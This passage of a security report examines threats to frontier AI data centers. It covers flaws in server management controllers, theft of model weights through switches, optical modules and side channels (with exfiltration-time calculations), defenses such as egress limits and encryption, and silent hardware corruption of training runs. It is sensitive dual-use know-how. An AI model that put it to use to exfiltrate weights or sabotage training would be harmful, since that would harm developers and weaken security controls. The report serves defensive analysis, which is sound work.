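The clearest evidence that attackers use controllers came in 2021, when researchers described the iLOBleed implant, which infected the controllers of HPE servers. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) links it to destructive attacks. According to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*, HP had already fixed the exploited flaw four years earlier, but the owners of the infected servers had not installed the fix. Prompt patching would have kept these attackers out, but it is less reliable once a server is infected, because an implant that controls the firmware may be able to interfere with later updates.

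Changes to a controller's firmware can also remain when a cloud provider passes a server from one customer to the next. In 2019, Eclypsium's researchers rented a whole physical server from IBM, altered its controller's firmware and found that the change was still there after they returned the server, as Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* reported. No real attacker is publicly known to have done the same. Providers can prevent such attacks by rewriting the firmware between customers, which IBM said it would do. A developer that is the only user of a new site faces less of this risk than one that rents servers other customers have used.

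Signed firmware is supposed to stop such alterations. The manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to each version, and the controller rejects any version whose signature isn't valid. In 2025 the security company Binarly found two flaws in how Supermicro's controllers made this check, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, which could allow an attacker to install altered firmware that passed as genuine. Binarly found them after Supermicro had fixed an earlier flaw. It told Ars Technica that the two flaws gave attackers "unprecedented persistence power" over Supermicro servers, including those in AI data centers. An attacker needs administrator access to the controller before using either flaw, so the flaws help attackers keep access they already have.

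Researchers and manufacturers have reported many more flaws in 2026. In early April Cisco fixed one that let an outsider become administrator of its servers' controllers, according to Network World (2026). In August HD Moore, a founder of the security company runZero, gave a conference talk about 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in products from eight vendors. Kerner (2026) reported in *Out of band, out of mind* that most had no fix at the time. The affected products include OpenBMC, which is open-source firmware, and Nvidia systems derived from it, according to TechSpot.

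runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* withholds the technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond, which protects customers but also means that outsiders can't yet check much of the work. Many of the flaws are useful only to someone who has already logged in, as TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* points out. Moore's answer is that attackers can combine them with other flaws that need no login. Some details came out in September, when a runZero researcher, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's login and privilege checks.

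### How many controllers are exposed

Several companies have counted controllers exposed to the public internet, where none should be. A week after CISA's warning, Censys' *July 2 Advisory* counted devices that seemed to run MegaRAC. In May 2026 Lava, a data center security company, counted controllers that answered IPMI requests. Moore's figures come from one scan of the internet and another of corporate networks.

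| Date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| July 2, 2025 | Internet-facing devices that probably run MegaRAC, fixed or not (Censys) | 4,110 |
| May 6, 2026 | Internet addresses that answered IPMI requests (Lava) | 36,872 |
| May 6, 2026 | Those that also gave out data derived from a password before login (Lava) | 24,650 |
| August 2026 | Internet-facing controllers (runZero) | More than 86,000, of which 54% had a critical flaw |
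| August 2026 | Controllers inside corporate networks (runZero) | 126,761, of which nearly 29% had a critical flaw |

An attacker can use the data in the third row to test password guesses on their own computers, without making failed login attempts that the owner might notice. Researchers described this weakness in 2013. TechSpot reports that as many as 75,000 controllers still had it in August 2026, while Kerner, covering the same researcher, reports that 23,000 to 25,000 actually gave out the data. The lower figure is close to Lava's, but the two may not be fully independent because both teams used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

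As BTW Media correctly points out, Lava counted addresses at one moment and has no evidence of how many machines intruders control. Plumb (2026) nevertheless writes in *A 13-year-old flaw* that attackers are gaining a foothold through exposed controllers. Lava did find one sign of an intruder, a ransom note on a controller's login page, but it isn't clear whether the intruder had encrypted anything on the server.

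Weak passwords make the exposure worse. Lava matched 2,340 named accounts to passwords on public lists. It also recovered the factory passwords of two recent Supermicro servers at a US company that rents out AI chips. The researchers did not log in, and the company closed the exposure after they reported it. Lava estimates that eight graphics chips could try every possible Supermicro factory password in about an hour. Each extra letter would multiply that time by 26, so four more letters would raise it to about 52 years. Supermicro told Lava that it would consider longer passwords for future hardware and that customers should change the factory password during setup anyway.

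None of these counts identifies a frontier AI developer. Kerner reports that some affected machines held a million dollars' worth of AI chips behind a login page with no password, but that is a small installation by frontier standards. Companies that run the largest sites have bigger security teams and more reason to keep controllers off the internet. The scan of corporate networks is more relevant to them because it shows how vulnerable controllers tend to be to an intruder already inside the network.

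### Isolation and patching

The main defense is to give the management network no direct connection to the internet. Administrators enter through a gateway that checks who they are, and a firewall blocks everyone else. If the network is well isolated, an outsider can't use the MegaRAC flaw or guess a factory password without first breaking in somewhere else. That should stop most amateurs and many criminals, though a leading state agency may well find another way in.

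Isolation can fail by accident. Many servers share a single network port with their controllers. If a controller's settings reset, it can get an address on whatever network that port is plugged into. Moore told Kerner that such mistakes are the usual reason controllers end up on the internet. Giving each controller its own port and cable avoids the problem but requires more cabling and switches.

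An attacker may also reach a controller through software that is allowed to use the management network. In July 2026 the OpenStack project, which makes open-source software for running clouds, fixed a flaw in its tool for setting up physical servers. A user with permission to set up a server could abuse the tool to send commands to that server's controller, according to OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026). A firewall would not have blocked the commands, because they came from a program it was supposed to let through. runZero also warns that an attacker may be able to use controllers to get around the barriers between networks.

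For these reasons, Moore recommends isolating each controller from the others and blocking each server from accessing its own controller. An intruder who takes over one controller then has no direct route to the others. Isolation matters a great deal at an AI site because a single management network may connect thousands of nearly identical servers, and one working attack could succeed on all of them.

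Patching is slow because a fix goes from the firmware company to the server maker and then to the operator. CISA warned about MegaRAC 106 days after the disclosure, so an operator who took four months to install the fix would have been vulnerable when attackers were already using the flaw. Large customers sometimes get a head start. Chamorro and Weekly explain in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that Cloudflare learned of critical flaws in its controller software from a trusted vendor. They also blame infrequent firmware updates for leaving servers vulnerable. Most of Moore's 123 flaws had no fix yet in August, so operators could not patch them.

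A controller also needs to refuse old versions of its firmware. An old version has a valid signature but may contain flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed. TechSpot reports that attackers with limited access can install such versions on some controllers.

### Interrupting service

Loss of service is the best-supported harm, since switching servers off is one of the controller's normal functions. Losing even one server can stop a training run until it restarts from the last checkpoint. Large sites routinely handle individual failures and keep spare servers for them, but an attacker with access to thousands of controllers could do far more damage. Eclypsium describes an attack that restarts servers repeatedly until staff physically intervene, although nobody has publicly reported one on a data center.

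If 10,000 servers each needed 20 minutes of a technician's time to restore the controller's firmware, recovery would take about 3,300 hours of work, or nearly three days for 50 technicians working around the clock. If the attacker had damaged the hardware, the operator would also have to wait for replacement parts. In a laboratory, researchers have reached a processor's voltage supply through a controller, so physical damage is a reasonable concern, but there is no public record of it at an AI site.

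Encrypting a server's memory doesn't stop an attacker from switching the server off. Signed firmware prevents some of the longest outages, because it makes it harder for an attacker to replace working firmware with a broken version. It doesn't block ordinary restart commands, so protection against those depends on keeping attackers off the controller and being able to disconnect the management network quickly.

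### Reaching the weights

During training and use, the weights are in the AI chips' memory, and copies pass through the servers' main memory and storage. The controller normally handles none of this data. To steal the weights, an attacker would have to use the controller to take over the operating system, as Nvidia's researchers did, or to read memory directly on a server whose design permits it. If the software on the server can read the weights, an attacker who takes over the running operating system can usually read them too.

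Disk encryption protects stored copies of the weights as long as the attacker can't get the key. With memory encryption, the processor also encrypts what it writes to memory, using a key that stays inside the chip, so a controller that reads the memory directly gets only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia AI chips have a related mode that blocks outside access to their memory. The operator has to turn these protections on and release the keys to the weights only to a server that has passed attestation, a cryptographic check of its firmware. Otherwise an attacker could restart the server with altered software and obtain the keys.

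The attacker would then have to get the weights out of the building. A typical management port carries one gigabit per second, so sending a terabyte would take at least 2.2 hours, compared with seconds on the data network. Management traffic normally consists of short commands and sensor readings, so anyone monitoring it would probably notice such a large transfer. An attacker who controls the operating system could try the data network instead, but at a well-run site it has its own firewalls and monitoring. How much access a compromised controller gives to the weights therefore depends mostly on memory protection and the separation between networks, and frontier developers publish few details about either.

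### Altering a training run

There is no public example of anyone using a management controller to alter a training run without being noticed. NVD lists a loss of "integrity" among the possible effects of the MegaRAC flaw, meaning that an attacker could change data or firmware on an affected machine. Producing a model with a chosen defect would require much more than that.

To do that, an attacker would probably have to use the controller to take over the operating system, then change the training software, the data or the saved checkpoints. After the initial access, this would be an ordinary software attack that requires detailed knowledge of how the developer trains its models. Interfering directly through power or startup settings is cruder and more likely to crash a server than to produce a useful error. Memory encryption and signed software make the software attack harder. Nvidia also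 advises operators to watch for unexpected changes to a controller's firmware, settings and logins, which could reveal an intruder before they reach the training software.

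## Could network hardware or physical signals give away model weights?

An attacker who controlled a switch, router or network card could use it to copy model weights and send them off the site. An optical module handles the same data but has almost no way to send it anywhere by itself, and there is no public case of one being used to steal data. Physical signals such as power use and electromagnetic emissions carry far too little information per second to reveal a whole frontier model, though they can reveal a cryptographic key. State hackers have spied through installed network equipment for years at a time, but no public case involves the weights of a frontier model.

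### Inside an optical module

Engineers call the switch or network card that holds an optical module its host. A diagram by Juniper Networks, which makes routers and switches, shows the main parts of an 800-gigabit module: a signal processor, a driver, a laser, a photonic chip, receiving optics and an amplifier. FiberMall's *Research and Design of 800G OSFP 2xDR4 Optical Transceiver Module*, a vendor's description of one such product, also lists a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip.

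The host sends electrical signals into the module over eight parallel channels. The signal processor corrects their distortion, the driver strengthens them, and the photonic chip imprints them on the laser's light. At the far end of the fiber, another module turns the light back into a weak current, amplifies it and recovers the bits. The microcontroller runs firmware that keeps the laser within its working range and reports temperatures and faults to the host.

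Most of the data sent between AI chips in different racks passes through these modules. During training, that includes intermediate results and corrections to the weights. It often includes the weights themselves, because many developers store only part of the model on each chip, and the chips fetch the rest over the network as needed. Each module therefore carries valuable data, but only the share that crosses its own link.

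Seeing the data is much easier than getting it out. An 800-gigabit link carries 100 gigabytes every second in each direction, and a module can store only a tiny fraction of that. Its management connection typically runs at a megabit per second or less, at least 800,000 times slower than the data link. According to OIF's *CMIS* (2025), a guide from the industry body that writes the management standard, the host controls this two-wire connection and reads the module's memory through a window of 256 bytes. The module answers requests and can raise an alarm on a few fixed-purpose pins. Software on the host would also have to read the stolen data and forward it, which normal switch software isn't designed to do. The data could also leave through the fiber, but that usually leads to another module in the same cluster.

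Engineers with legitimate reasons to get data out of a module have run into the same obstacle. *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC* (2026) describes a way to measure how the strength of the light changes along a fiber, using "coherent" modules, a more complex type that network operators use mainly over longer distances. Sending the raw signal to an outside server was impractical, because the module's interface was too slow and because the signal processor, the module, the host switch and the controlling software would all have had to support the transfer. The engineers did the analysis inside the signal processor instead. This is good evidence that a module can't easily export its traffic even with its manufacturer's help, but it also means that some modules can do more computing than their reputation suggests.

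Some newer modules, called "linear" modules, leave out the signal processor, mainly to save power, and rely on the host's chip to clean up the signal. They also have one fewer programmable part for an attacker to alter.

### Switches and network cards

Unlike a module, a switch reads the address on each packet, a small unit of data, and forwards the packet accordingly. Most switches can also copy selected traffic to a second destination, which administrators use for troubleshooting. An intruder who controls the switch's operating system can use the same function to spy, sending the copy over the switch's existing network connections.

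Network cards are even closer to the weights. In AI clusters, they often read and write the AI chips' memory directly, bypassing the server's main processor to save time. If the card also encrypts outgoing traffic, it handles the data before encryption. An attacker who compromised the card could then read data that would already be encrypted when it reached a compromised switch further along.

Neither part automatically offers a way to get data off the site. The network that joins AI chips during training is often separate from the one that leads to the internet, so an intruder on a training switch would still have to reach a machine connected to both, such as a storage server or management system. Routers at the edge of the site connect directly to the outside, but at a well-run site unencrypted weights rarely pass through them.

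### The dispute over modules

The argument about optical modules became prominent in August 2026, when Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) described a planned US ban on new models of Chinese optical modules. Its sources said the ban was meant to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI policy expert at a Washington advisory firm, said, "Transceivers definitely pose a risk."

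A few weeks earlier, the FCC order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) had cited two scholars at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, who named optical transceivers among the components attackers could exploit. The order's own reasoning is more cautious, saying that a malicious component might intercept or steal information "depending on the component's function, privileges, and integration into the device." The technical literature it cites there covers tampered chips, phone modems and computer firmware. Industry groups told the commission that its category of "logic-bearing" hardware was too vague to apply.

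Cignal AI, which analyzes the optical equipment market, rejects the concern, concluding that there is "no bona fide security risk." It argues that modules have no external management connection and can't store or analyze traffic, and that the equipment that manages them isn't Chinese. Large cloud companies also often specify encryption on the link.

The consultants interviewed in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) were divided over the risk. Aman Mahapatra, strategy chief at a technology consultancy, called a transceiver module "a comparatively dumb device" and thought security chiefs should worry more about their software suppliers and stolen logins. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, pointed to compromised firmware updates, falsified diagnostic readings and, in the worst case, interference during a political crisis. Schuman describes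 the concern as valid but "hypothetical at the moment," which matches the public evidence, since no one has published an examination of a module with a malicious function.

Cignal AI is more convincing on theft because it identifies what the scenario lacks, a route for getting the data out. Its claim that modules can't analyze traffic is too broad, since the fiber-monitoring work runs a demanding analysis inside a coherent module. But that analysis measures the light and doesn't read the messages, and Cignal AI notes that American and European companies dominate the coherent market. The lack of a direct management connection could also be temporary. OIF is drafting electrical specifications for managing modules over Ethernet, and some of these modules might become reachable as separate network devices, depending on how operators connected them.

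Tsukerman's examples are mostly about disruption. A module with no way to send data out can still cause disruption by failing or working badly, which a firmware update could bring about. The case for caution about modules is therefore stronger for availability than for the secrecy of weights.

Companies throughout the dispute have money at stake. Shares in three American module makers rose by 7 to 18 percent after the Reuters report. Microsoft, a very large buyer, was lobbying against a ban in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. In their first comments, reported in TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026), the Chinese manufacturers discussed whether the ban existed but not the security question.

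### Espionage through installed equipment

The nearest precedents are break-ins to routers and similar devices already in use. The best known are by Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group linked to the Chinese state. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that the group had broken into several major American telephone companies. It had taken records of who called whom, which press reports said covered more than a million people, and had copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In a small number of cases, it had also taken the content of calls and messages by people in government and politics.

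In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries published a joint warning about hackers who had been breaking into routers since at least 2021. The hackers altered the routers to keep their access, copied passing traffic and collected administrators' login details. The FBI said they had hit at least 200 American organizations and had been active in 80 countries. In one break-in that Cisco's researchers investigated, the hackers had kept their access for more than three years. Cisco found that they mostly got in with stolen passwords. It confirmed only one case in which they used a software flaw, which had been public since 2018.

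Salt Typhoon also spent about nine months of 2024 inside the network of one US state's Army National Guard, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that became public in July 2025. The hackers collected network configurations and traffic between that network and its counterparts in every other state. This case is closer to an attack on an AI company than the telephone cases are, because the victim was an organization with its own internal network and the hackers took information that would help them get into other networks.

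Two sets of intrusions into Juniper routers became public in early 2025. In January the telecommunications company Lumen described malware that waited in a router's memory for a special signal. The campaign ran from mid-2023 to at least mid-2024, and its targets included semiconductor, energy and manufacturing companies. In March Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported that a different group, UNC3886, had put six custom backdoors on Juniper routers that were no longer supported. One of them switched off the router's activity logs. The group had legitimate login details for a system that staff used to manage network devices. Neither company published a list of what the hackers took.

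The breach of F5, which sells equipment that directs and inspects network traffic for large organizations, shows how spying on a manufacturer can endanger its customers. F5 discovered in August 2025 that state hackers had long-term access to its product development systems, and announced this in October. The hackers had copied parts of the source code of its main product, details of flaws that F5 had not yet fixed or published, and configuration information for a small share of customers. Bloomberg reported that they had been in F5's systems for at least a year. Outside reviewers found no sign that the hackers had altered F5's software, but stolen source code and flaw reports make it easier to break into equipment that customers have already installed.

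Hackers in this kind of espionage often stay inside a network for a long time. In September 2025, Google reported on Brickstorm, a backdoor that suspected Chinese hackers put on network appliances and other systems where ordinary security software doesn't run. The average intrusion went unnoticed for 393 days.

In February 2026, Singapore's cybersecurity agency announced that UNC3886 had attacked all four of the country's main telecommunications operators. The group had used a previously unknown flaw to get past a firewall and had taken a small amount of technical data. The agency found no evidence that the group had taken customer records. In the same month, Cisco disclosed that since at least 2023 hackers had been exploiting a flaw in its SD-WAN products, which control traffic between an organization's sites.

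These cases are strong evidence that leading state agencies can control network equipment for a year or more without the owner noticing, but weaker evidence that they can use it to steal weights. Most of the devices were at the edge of a network or carried traffic between organizations, where an AI company would probably encrypt its weights. The data the hackers are known to have taken, such as call records, passwords and source code, is also small compared with a frontier model. The passwords may matter most, since an administrator's login can help an attacker reach the weights without any special hardware.

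Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on protecting AI from top-priority state attacks, said in the talk *Security* that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. She estimated that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. If that was right, a capable state agency would probably have had easier ways to steal weights than tampering with a switch.

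### What power use and emissions reveal

A chip's current draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the calculation it performs and the numbers it uses. An attacker who can measure these signals may be able to work backwards to the numbers. The method suits cryptographic keys because a key is short and the chip uses it repeatedly, so an attacker can average thousands of measurements to cancel out the noise. It suits model weights less well because, although the chip also reuses them, there are vastly more of them and it processes many at once.

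IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side channels. It adds that independent researchers find the hardware difficult to study because manufacturers don't publish their designs. The published work is therefore mostly experiments on smaller or simpler equipment.

*Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren, 2018) examined shared data centers, where several customers keep their own servers on the same power system. When one customer's servers draw more power, they cause faint ripples in the voltage that all the customers receive. On a prototype, an attacker measuring the voltage at its own servers could estimate the other customers' power use with a correlation above 0.9. The paper focused on availability, because an attacker who knows when the system is near its limit can add load at the worst moment. In simulation, the attacker caught 64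 percent of those moments.

This signal gives the total power use of a group of servers. At an AI site it might show when a training run starts or stops, but it would contain practically no information about individual weights. A frontier developer that occupies a whole building also has no neighboring customers on its power system, though a developer renting part of a shared building may have them.

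In *PowerHammer*, also from 2018, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel deliberately sent data over power lines from computers that had no network connection. They installed malware that varied the processor's workload, and a sensor on the power line picked up the resulting changes. Researchers call this a covert channel because software inside the machine cooperates with a listener outside. It reached about 1,000 bits per second when the sensor was on the line that fed the computer and about 10 bits per second at the building's main electrical panel.

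PowerHammer assumes that the attacker already has software on the machine and a sensor on the wiring, which is a strong assumption for a guarded site. The experiments also used individual computers, whereas thousands of AI servers whose power use rises and falls together would produce much more noise. A double-conversion UPS would probably weaken the signal before it reached the grid side.

Two later projects came closer to stealing a model. In *BarraCUDA*, which first appeared in December 2023, Peter Horvath and colleagues measured electromagnetic emissions from Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, and recovered the weights of neural networks running on it. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Ashley Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University did a similar experiment on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power AI chip. They recovered the type and size of each layer in the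 network with 99.91 percent accuracy, but not its weights.

Both teams had the device in front of them and could place a probe close to the chip. The devices use a few watts, compared with roughly 1,400 for an Nvidia B300. ResNet-50, one of the networks in the *TPUXtract* tests, has about 25 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 40,000 times larger and runs on many chips. *BarraCUDA* showed that a graphics chip can leak weights, but nobody has shown publicly that the method works on a data center chip under its metal cooling plate, let alone on a cluster.

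More recent experiments have used real server hardware. *NVBleed* (2025) studied NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia chips in the same server. One program could use the traffic on this connection to identify what kind of application another was running, in some cases across the barrier between two cloud customers. Two cooperating programs could also pass each other more than 70,000 bits per second. Such leaks are a risk for customers who share a server, but they matter less to a developer that runs only its own software on its machines, unless an intruder has already got in.

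In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe the signals between a server's processor and its memory. The team extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD servers use for attestation. With those keys they could also make an unprotected Nvidia AI chip appear to be running in its protected mode. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its software, and Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to resist such attacks. *TEE.fail* is the most relevant of these experiments to frontier sites because it targeted current processors and stole keys.

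### How long would it take to move the weights?

The time a theft takes is the number of bits divided by the speed of the channel. A model with one trillion weights of one byte each has 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, this gives

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

The table applies the same division to faster and slower channels, with a common size of cryptographic key for comparison.

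| Speed | Example | One trillion one-byte weights | One 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 gigabits per second | A current network card | 10 seconds | Under a billionth of a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | A typical management port | 2.2 hours | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | Roughly the upper limit of a module's management connection | 93 days | 0.0003 seconds |
| 70 kilobits per second | *NVBleed*, between two cooperating programs | 3.6 years | 0.004 seconds |
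| 1 kilobit per second | *PowerHammer*, near the computer | 250 years | 0.3 seconds |
| 10 bits per second | *PowerHammer*, at the main panel | 25,000 years | 26 seconds |

These times assume that the channel works without errors or pauses, so a real theft would take longer. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters according to TechNode, so every time in the weights column would be 2.4 times as long for that model. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could halve the time by rounding each weight to half a byte, but a one-kilobit channel would still be impractical.

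Slow channels therefore threaten keys rather than whole models. Someone who steals the key to an encrypted disk still needs a copy of the disk's contents, which is as large as the weights. The theft is most damaging when the attacker already has the encrypted file, perhaps from a poorly guarded backup, or when the key works as a login and lets the attacker copy the weights over a fast network. Operators can limit the damage by replacing keys often and by keeping them in special chips that never release them. Good encryption of network traffic also uses temporary keys, so a long-term key stolen today doesn't unlock traffic recorded last year.

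The middle of the table deserves more attention than it usually gets. An intruder who stayed for 393 days, the average in Google's Brickstorm cases, could remove a terabyte at 236 kilobits per second, which is less than a video call uses. A year-old model is worth less to a competitor than a new one, but it may still be worth stealing.

### Limits on outgoing data

An outbound limit, or egress limit, makes model weights harder to steal because they are so large. The operator sends all traffic leaving the protected network through a few gateways, which count it and block or report anything above a set amount. Encrypting or disguising the weights doesn't help the thief, because the gateways count traffic without having to identify it. They need to total that traffic over weeks or months, because a limit that covers only sudden peaks would miss a transfer at 236 kilobits per second.

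Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind for the systems that hold its model weights, also citing the weights' large size. It called the controls preliminary and didn't publish the limit. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had begun to block outside connections unless staff explicitly approved them. Such a policy restricts where data can go, and it works well alongside a limit on how much can leave.

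A limit on outgoing data is easier to set for a training cluster than for one that serves customers. A training cluster needs to send out little besides status reports and the occasional checkpoint, so its operator can set a very low limit and approve large transfers individually. A cluster that serves customers has to send out answers all day. If it sent 100 million answers a day at 4,000 bytes each, that would be 400 gigabytes a day, and a terabyte of weights would equal two and a half days of normal output. Its operator has to check that outgoing data consists of answers, or separate the machines that hold the weights from those that connect to the internet.

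The outbound limit also has to run on equipment the intruder doesn't control. If the gateway is a router with a hidden backdoor, as in the Juniper cases, its count of outgoing data may be false, so a second device from another manufacturer gives better protection. No outbound limit will stop the theft of a 32-byte key, or stop someone from carrying out a disk or a laptop. Thiergart says that protection against a top-priority state operation may require "air-gapping," or having no connection to outside networks. That removes the network route but makes it hard to serve customers from the same machines.

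### Encrypted links

Link encryption scrambles data before it enters a cable and unscrambles it at the other end, so someone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data. The usual standard for Ethernet is MACsec, which protects each connection between two neighboring devices.

Whether MACsec also protects against a malicious optical module depends on which component encrypts the data. If the switch or network card does it, the module receives only encrypted data, which largely removes the risk of theft. If the module's own signal processor does it, the module receives the data in readable form. Both arrangements are in use or in development. In June 2026 OIF (2026) announced a MACsec project for the next generation of modules, which run at 1.6 terabits per second, in which the module's signal processor would do the encrypting. The project is meant for very large cloud companies, whose links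 to the surrounding city require encryption. Cignal AI's use of MACsec as a reason not to worry about modules therefore holds only for links where the switch or network card encrypts the data.

MACsec doesn't protect against a compromised switch, because each switch decrypts the data, reads the address and encrypts it again for the next link. Protecting against this requires encrypting data all the way from one server to another. Current network cards can do this, and Google has published PSP, a method it developed for its own data centers, but the cards still have to be trustworthy. Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, showed that an eavesdropper could often guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from these patterns alone, though the attack revealed nothing about the model's weights.

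Cloud companies commonly encrypt traffic that leaves their buildings. Microsoft, for example, says it uses MACsec encryption on customer traffic between its data centers. Much less is public about encryption on the links between AI chips inside a building. Any delay on those links slows down thousands of chips, and operators have traditionally relied on physical security to protect them. Nvidia's recent chips can encrypt the connections between them, but frontier developers generally don't say whether they turn this on during training.

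## Could faulty or tampered hardware corrupt a training run unnoticed?

Faulty hardware has corrupted training runs at Google and Meta without raising an error. Once engineers suspected a problem, they traced it to particular machines within minutes or days, but some corruption may never be noticed. The public evidence suggests that such errors usually do little harm to the finished model but occasionally ruin it. Deliberate corruption is much less documented. Researchers have made processors calculate wrongly by changing their voltage, but no publicly known case involves a frontier training run. An attacker would find it far harder to make a model behave in a chosen way than to make it perform worse.

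### How often training hardware fails by accident

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. At large sites it mostly comes from manufacturing defects and aging parts. A defect may cause errors only at certain temperatures or under certain workloads, so an affected chip can pass its factory tests and start producing wrong results months later.

Meta published an unusually detailed record of interruptions to Llama 3's training, which used about 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed only six of these to silent data corruption.

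*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent record, from a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table compares it with the Llama 3 record. The Llama 3 rate per server assumes eight GPUs in each server.

| | Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 678 |
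| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | About 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 50 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 155 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 36 |
| Power supplies | 3 | Not listed |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), including other numerical errors |

Servers became more reliable overall, and power supplies rarely appear in either record. Silent corruption accounts for a larger share in the later record partly because the category there also includes calculations that visibly failed to produce a number. All 37 interruptions came from seven servers. Engineers took several hours to several days to find the cause of each, whereas automated tools handled most other failures.

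Google's first Gemini report, *Gemini* (2023), said that silent corruption could be expected to affect training every week or two. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a more precise figure. Google's system repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because something looked suspicious, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption:

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015, or about one step in 6,700.

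Google doesn't say there how long a step took. If each took 20 seconds, the average for a normal step in Meta's large runs, this would mean a corrupted step about every day and a half. A single faulty chip can corrupt several steps, so there may have been fewer separate faults than corrupted steps.

New types of chip can bring new failures. In October 2026, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* described how Meta added AMD chips to a group of machines that had previously used only Nvidia's. The failure rate of training jobs has more than halved from its peak, after engineers fixed several problems, including silent corruption, but it is still approaching the rate on the Nvidia machines. Sabotage would be hardest to recognize during such a period, when engineers expect failures.

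All these figures count only the corruption that somebody noticed. They set a minimum for how often it happens.

### What silent errors do to a model

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. A cloud company gave them access to 15 servers that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. They removed every other source of variation, so healthy servers always produced identical results and any difference had to come from faulty hardware.

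They first examined individual parts of the calculation, replacing the faulty server's results with the correct ones after each part so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors in this test. The worst got nearly 3 percent of the values wrong in one part of the model, while the best of the twelve made less than one error per trillion values. Errors tended to come in bursts, and a few wrong values differed from the correct ones by a factor of trillions.

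The team then measured the effect on the gradient, the set of corrections that training applies to the weights at each step. If *g* is the correct gradient and *g′* is the faulty server's version, the size of the error is

‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖

where the double bars mean the overall length of a list of numbers. The largest error on any server at any step was 5.1 percent, and on 12 of the 15 servers it never reached 2 percent.

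Finally, the team let the errors accumulate. The training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, looked the same on the faulty servers as on the healthy one, but the weights gradually drifted apart. On one faulty server, the weights matched the healthy server's exactly for 450 steps before drifting. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty servers, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, after which the two models would diverge even without further errors.

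When the team gave an existing model with 7 billion weights further training on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty servers still produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from the healthy server's model no more than if the team had shuffled the training data differently. The exception was one server whose loss jumped near the end of training on one task. Its finished model got none of the test questions right, compared with 91 percent for the healthy server's model. Loss jumped similarly on two other servers, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

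This experiment probably exaggerates the effect of small errors, because the faulty server did all the calculations, whereas a large run averages the gradients from many servers. If 2,000 servers contributed equally and one had an error of 5.1 percent, the average would be wrong by roughly 0.0026 percent. Averaging does not protect against enormous errors, since a number a trillion times too large is still far too large after division by 2,000. Salpekar and colleagues traced one case to 32 neighboring weights, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

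The experiment may also understate the danger because its runs were much shorter than a frontier run, and because all 15 servers had failed the cloud company's tests, so it didn't cover servers whose faults those tests miss.

The way chips store numbers helps explain why most errors disappear and a few are disastrous. A common format for AI training uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and seven for its digits. An error in one digit bit changes the number by at most 50%. An error in the highest exponent bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao flipped individual bits while training small language models on a single GPU, and only errors in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

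The timing of the error also mattered. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Errors in the forward pass mostly faded, but errors in the backward pass went into the weights, and some raised the size of the gradient from its normal value of about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) partly disagrees about the forward pass. It found lasting effects from errors in the part that determines which earlier words the model pays attention to.

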